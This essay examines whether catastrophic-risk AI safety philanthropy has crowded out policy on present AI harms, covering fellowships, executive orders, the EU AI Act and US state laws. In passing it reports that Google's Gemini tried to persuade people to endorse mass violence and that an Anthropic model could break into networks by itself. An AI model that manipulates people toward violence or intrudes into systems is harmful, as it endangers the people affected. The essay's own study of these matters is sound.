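The comparison is different for lawyers, social scientists and policy analysts. Few of them could earn an OpenAI engineer's salary, so a well-paid post at an AI safety organisation may be the best offer they get. AI safety organisations and groups working on present harms both want people who understand regulation and can follow a technical argument, and such people are scarce. Non-technical work has also been the fastest-growing part of AI safety. Between 15 and 20 fellowships now prepare people for AI policy work, probably several hundred people a year. Someone deciding between one of these fellowships and a job at a digital rights group faces the kind of choice that the displacement argument describes.

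## Laws and policymakers' time

Some policy specialists recruited into AI safety go on to advise legislators, and critics fear that this hurts bills on present harms. A legislature passes only a few laws on any subject each year, so the people who brief its members can influence which harms it tackles. Catastrophic-risk donors have clearly gained access to officials in Washington, London and Brussels. But most AI laws deal with present harms, and rules against discrimination seem to have lost ground mainly because of business opposition and party politics.

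### The Horizon fellowships

Critics argue that donors pay for fellows, think tanks and campaigns, and that the people they fund influence what officials study. Officials then spend more of their time on catastrophic risk, the critics say, and measures against present harms fail when they would otherwise have passed.

Politico documented the first two steps in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays people with technical expertise to work in government. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence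 to develop advanced AI. A 1970 US law allows non-profits to pay these fellows' salaries.

Open Philanthropy also funded much of the outside expert advice that Congress received. It had given $97 million to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and more than $15 million that year to the think tank RAND. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, drafted a licensing plan and told members of the Omidyar Network that about 40 congressional staff had seen it. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* describes a smaller think tank funded less directly, by a research group to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance.

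Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that advocates felt they had "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and thought licences would protect the largest companies from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

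Those named rejected most of these claims. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had not taken an active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that licensing would burden rich companies more than small ones. RAND's spokesperson said analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Heinrich's office said the senator made the decisions and senior staff supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI.

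These denials don't rule out influence. An office that gains a biosecurity specialist will probably do more about biosecurity, even if nobody tells the specialist what to think. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it would not require any particular worldview. But Politico did not identify a bill on present harms that a fellow had weakened or delayed, so its evidence supports the first two steps of the argument better than the last two.

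Horizon has grown since then, and its fellows work on varied subjects. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host that wants them. One fellow was auditing AI tools for equity, so a catastrophic-risk donor was partly paying for work on present harms. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, the institute received $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave 39% of it. More than half came through charities that manage money for other donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be larger. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $75,000.

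By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One fellow was placed with Jim Banks, a Republican senator who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour restrictions on chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the measure out of the defence act it passed that December.

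### Senator Heinrich's office

AlgorithmWatch's main example of this kind of influence comes from Heinrich's office. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz there in 2022, and that Schumer later made Heinrich one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. For European readers, they compare this to a foundation paying for a European Parliament member's adviser, and that member then leading the drafting of AI law. They conclude that effective altruist organisations had a direct channel of influence.

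The order of events makes the fellowship seem more important than it probably was. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice to lead the work with or without a fellow. His office also had help from AI companies. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Heinrich and Rounds each received a second fellow through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the programme's six AI fellows, and Horizon itself contributed $150,000. A former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI had suggested the scheme at a dinner in July, and the fellows arrived within months.

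If fellows who work on catastrophic risk can influence senators, fellows paid partly by Google can too. The Senate's work on AI led to a May 2024 policy roadmap that proposed $32 billion a year for AI research, which looks more like a victory for industry and universities than for people who fear extinction.

Public-interest funders also pay for congressional fellows. TechCongress has placed nearly 100 technology fellows in congressional offices since 2015, and Bordelon reports that the Ford Foundation is among its funders. TechCongress's founder was once a congressional aide who could find nobody in Congress to explain a cybersecurity bill and had to ask a large technology company. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and although two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay, under a third can. Public-interest and existential-risk donors are both paying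 to make up for expertise that Congress cut or did not retain.

Companies have other ways to reach these officials. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London paid for by a group full of industry lobbyists. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen aides flew to Austin to meet companies that want Congress to override state AI rules. Industry lobbying may also have undone some of the donors' work. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, another Politico article, describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta that made some legislators less worried about advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by such systems a year earlier, was no longer convinced that Congress had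 to crack down on them.

### What federal documents cover

One way to test whether catastrophic risk has taken over Washington's agenda is to check whether it dominates what federal officials write about AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents last active between January 2020 and January 2026. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed, specific measures.

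| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
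| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI that pursues its own goals, the risk most specific to AI safety. Privacy and fraud come up much more often than either. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also come up more often than discrimination, but Congress would worry about terrorists and China even without Moskovitz's influence. Labour is the harm most plausibly neglected, since inequality and worse jobs appear in only 36 documents.

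These figures have several weaknesses. They include bills that never passed as well as laws, and they leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as civil rights laws. A language model sorted the documents, and MIT, which ran the project, warns that it tended to overstate coverage in documents that used governance language. CSET, a major recipient of Open Philanthropy funding, compiled the archive, and one of the study's authors works for an AI safety group. The study also gives six-year totals rather than a trend, so it can't show whether interest in discrimination fell after catastrophic-risk funding rose.

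Congress's record is a better test of the "one shot" argument. *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), by the non-profit research group Future of Privacy Forum, lists only one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that affects private AI companies, and that law addresses a present harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them.

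### The 2023 executive order

Donors' influence is easiest to trace in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, noted that RAND's chief executive had admitted helping the White House with the order. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government records of their training and safety tests. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a few weeks before. Cruz was hostile to RAND and accused it of helping the government to censor Americans, but RAND did not deny having contributed to the order.

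The same order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the order as an example of a document in which different communities each found their own idea of safety. An executive order can always have another section, so RAND's drafts need not have taken space from civil rights. White House staff had limited time, but they also carried out parts of the order that dealt with present harms. *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the guidance that followed in March 2024, which set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety.

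President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending its rules on both kinds of risk. On 2 June 2026 he told the government to test advanced models for hacking ability before their release, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), but the civil rights provisions have not returned. National security and party politics explain this difference better than philanthropy does, though a critic could call it the displacement that Raji feared. Trump acted after Anthropic had built a model that could break into computer networks by itself, and his administration had long been hostile both to civil rights rules for AI and to the donors who pay for AI safety.

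### The EU AI Act

European legislators had settled much of their approach to present harms before worry about extinction became widespread. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included bans on some uses of AI and rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, without removing the protections against discrimination. In the final 2024 text, 44 of the 113 articles are in the chapter on high-risk systems and six are in the chapter on general-purpose models.

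The timetable is less favourable to people affected by present harms. The bans took effect in February 2025, and in August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. It did not propose the same delay for the rules on the most advanced models. Protection against losing a job because of biased software would therefore arrive later than protection against rogue AI.

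Industry had more to do with this than catastrophic-risk donors. The Commission was trying to "simplify" its technology rules after companies and some governments complained about the cost, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The high-risk rules also affect many thousands of employers, banks and public bodies, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Donors who worry about extinction gain nothing when banks get another year to check their credit software. Meanwhile, public-interest funders were trying to protect the Act. The European AI & Society Fund hired a legal academic to identify the provisions its grantees should defend, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

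Donors have more influence over how the EU enforces the rules for advanced models. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main risks companies had to assess. The final version requires detailed work on four risks: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but less systematically. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of extinction from AI, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

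This is probably the strongest case of displacement in any government's AI policy, because discrimination was on the list of risks and was then removed. But AI companies, which took part in the consultations, also wanted a short list because each extra risk meant more testing. Some experts also argued that discrimination depends on how a bank or an employer uses a model, which the high-risk rules were supposed to cover. That argument was reasonable until the Commission proposed to delay those rules.

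Philanthropy also pays for some of the testing. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, writes that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the rules on manipulation. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $700,000 to two groups developing tests for the Office. One of them, FAR.AI, had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. Manipulation is both a present harm and a possible route to catastrophe, so these grants help both causes. But if the Office depends on donated tests, it will find it easiest to enforce rules on the risks that donors care about.

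*Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, shows that the argument is now being made in Brussels. Groups that work on present harms have less money to compete. In 2025, the European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for projects to hold users of AI to account and could support only 15.

### State laws in 2025 and 2026

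American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress, so their choices are a better guide to how legislators divide their time. According to New York University's Center on Technology Policy, the states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, not counting laws on data centres (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

Very few of these concern catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety plans, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. By July 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill with yearly outside audits, and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at companies that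 develop such models. In the same six months, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots. Most of them require warnings that the chatbot is not human and protection against self-harm. At least six more laws restricted how health insurers use AI.

Bills show a similar pattern. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies.

| Subject of the bill | Share of bills, 2025 |
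|---|---|
| High-risk automated decisions | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| "AI safety" | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| The most advanced models | 2.9% |

Bills on advanced models and bills labelled "AI safety", some of which may not have concerned catastrophes, together made up 8.3% of the total, a smaller share than employment bills alone. But bills on advanced models were more likely to succeed. Two of about six became law, while none of the roughly 25 bills on high-risk automated decisions, the main subject of laws against algorithmic discrimination, created a new stand-alone law that year.

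The critics' best evidence from the states is that SB 53 passed while protections against algorithmic discrimination were weakened. Colorado passed a broad law against such discrimination in 2024, but legislators postponed it and then scaled it back significantly in 2026. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protection across the country.

The two kinds of law face different opponents, however. In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments limiting the RAISE Act to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Only a few companies are that large, and they can easily afford to write safety plans. Colorado's original law applied to employers, landlords, insurers and hospitals as well as AI developers. Gluck and her colleagues found that industry and free-market groups opposed such laws as a threat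 to innovation. Trump also opposed them. His December 2025 order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's discrimination rules for criticism but left room for laws on child safety, one of the subjects on which states then legislated most.

Displacement is also hard to reconcile with where each kind of law passed. Colorado retreated from its discrimination law without having passed a catastrophic-risk law that might have displaced it. California and New York, the first states to regulate advanced models, were also early to regulate companion chatbots, and did both in the same year. Perhaps a legislature that hires staff and holds hearings on one AI risk finds it easier to act on another. Or some states may just be more willing to regulate, in which case California might have passed even more laws on present harms without SB 53. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor vetoed a bill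 to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers had lobbied against the bill, and nothing suggests that the governor traded it for SB 53.

More recent warnings about catastrophe came too late to influence most of these decisions. Calls to slow advanced AI development became much louder in the second half of 2026, but most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July.

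### What the counts leave out

Counts of state AI laws and bills differ widely because trackers include different things. In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) put the number of new state laws in 2025 at roughly 100, while New York University counted 159. The Future of Privacy Forum found only 27 over three years because it left out laws that don't affect private companies. Counts of bills for 2025 vary too. Gluck and colleagues sorted 210, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports a count of 589, and the total is more than 1,000 if every bill that mentions AI is counted.

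Counting laws doesn't measure how much each one matters. SB 53 counts as one law, and so does a requirement to tell patients they are talking to a chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) includes two laws on employment, one of which applies only in New York City. A short law that courts enforce may protect more people than a long one that companies ignore. Someone who thinks SB 53 lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill millions could reasonably value it above all 14 chatbot laws, but it would have no value to a person who considers the danger imaginary.

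Counting laws also misses the time that legislators spend on bills that fail. California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, occupied legislators, companies and journalists for much of 2024 before the governor vetoed it. It may have taken more of the legislature's attention than a dozen minor bills that passed. Hours of hearings and staff time would measure displacement better, but no tracker appears to record them.

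### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

A small group can influence a summit's guest list and programme more easily than a legislature's agenda. Catastrophic risk dominated the roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Politico reported at the time that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely ran Britain's work on advanced AI. Donors had helped to build that community, so they probably bear some responsibility for the summit's focus. The government also had its own reasons, including a wish to lead on a subject that no other country had claimed.

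Other politicians challenged the agenda immediately. According to Wang, Kamala Harris, the American vice president at the time, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, then asked, "is that not existential for her?" The next full summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, included work and AI in the public interest among its themes, and people in AI safety complained that it neglected their concerns. Bletchley may have diverted two days of ministers' attention from present harms, but it did not set the agenda for later meetings.

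The AI Safety Institute, which Britain founded around the time of Bletchley, is a more lasting example. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Philanthropy had helped to train some of its staff, including Souly, who changed careers with a grant from Coefficient Giving. Catastrophic-risk donors also want the institute to survive. In 2026 Founders Pledge gave a British think tank $100,000 for polling and publicity to defend the institute, because political support for it had weakened.

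But the institute had always concentrated on advanced models, so dropping bias removed only a small part of its work. The new name emphasised security over safety, and the government announced it days after Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive AI. The government wanted good relations with Trump and more investment from AI companies, so it had good reason to drop the word "bias". The institute now studies crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

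The American institute changed similarly a month later. New instructions to its outside partners dropped any mention of AI fairness and added a request to reduce "ideological bias." The American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla had feared this in 2024, when they asked the institute not to lose sight of known harms. But the instructions also dropped "AI safety" and "responsible AI," and in June the government took "safety" out of the institute's name. Catastrophic-risk donors were probably not behind the change, since it removed their own cause too. The Trump administration objected to fairness as a left-wing idea and to safety as an obstacle to innovation.

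### The charge of too much regulation

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, instead accused the same donors of turning Americans against AI. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on the effort. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict rules or a halt to advanced AI and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

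Open Philanthropy replied that it valued technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which these billionaires don't talk about. This objection is good because if donors had created the public's distrust, we would expect people to fear rogue AI most, but they rank it well below job losses. The comparison with China is weak evidence because the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy.

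Sacks and the AI ethics critics agree that a few donors have great influence over AI policy. But if Sacks is right that these donors have made Americans more suspicious of AI in general, suspicious voters will probably support rules on chatbots and hiring software too. Catastrophic-risk money would then be helping the work on present harms that the ethics critics say it crowds out.

Cruz had made a similar accusation in the 2024 letter to RAND, where he criticised the Biden administration's "woke AI 'safety' standards". He treated the testing of advanced models and work on misinformation, which is a present harm, as parts of one plan to control speech. Politicians who oppose AI regulation often don't distinguish between the two camps, which gives the camps a reason to cooperate.

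### Campaigns against federal pre-emption

The two camps' clearest common interest is in preventing pre-emption, in which the federal government overrides state laws. In 2025 Republican senators tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. It would have threatened SB 53, then still a bill, along with Colorado's law on discrimination and the new rules for chatbots. The Future of Life Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the moratorium, as did many state officials from both parties, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This shared opposition doesn't prove that the two camps coordinated their campaigns, but neither could have protected its own laws without also protecting the other's.

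Trump's December 2025 order revived the threat by creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raising the possibility of withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain part of the fall, though states with more broadband money at stake were not clearly more cautious. Groups that want rules on hiring software and groups that want audits of advanced models both lose when a state decides not to legislate.

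The two sides have also supported some of the same bills. A Californian group that campaigns on incomes and corporate power sponsored SB 53 alongside AI safety groups. The law protects whistleblowers and begins planning for a public computing centre that would give researchers an alternative to the large companies. The centre is closer to the usual aims of AI ethics than to preventing extinction. Cooperation is harder when the federal government exempts some state laws from its opposition but not others. Because Trump's order spared child safety laws but attacked Colorado's rules on discrimination, a compromise in Congress could protect children from chatbots, or even keep some rules for advanced models, while ending state protection against biased software.
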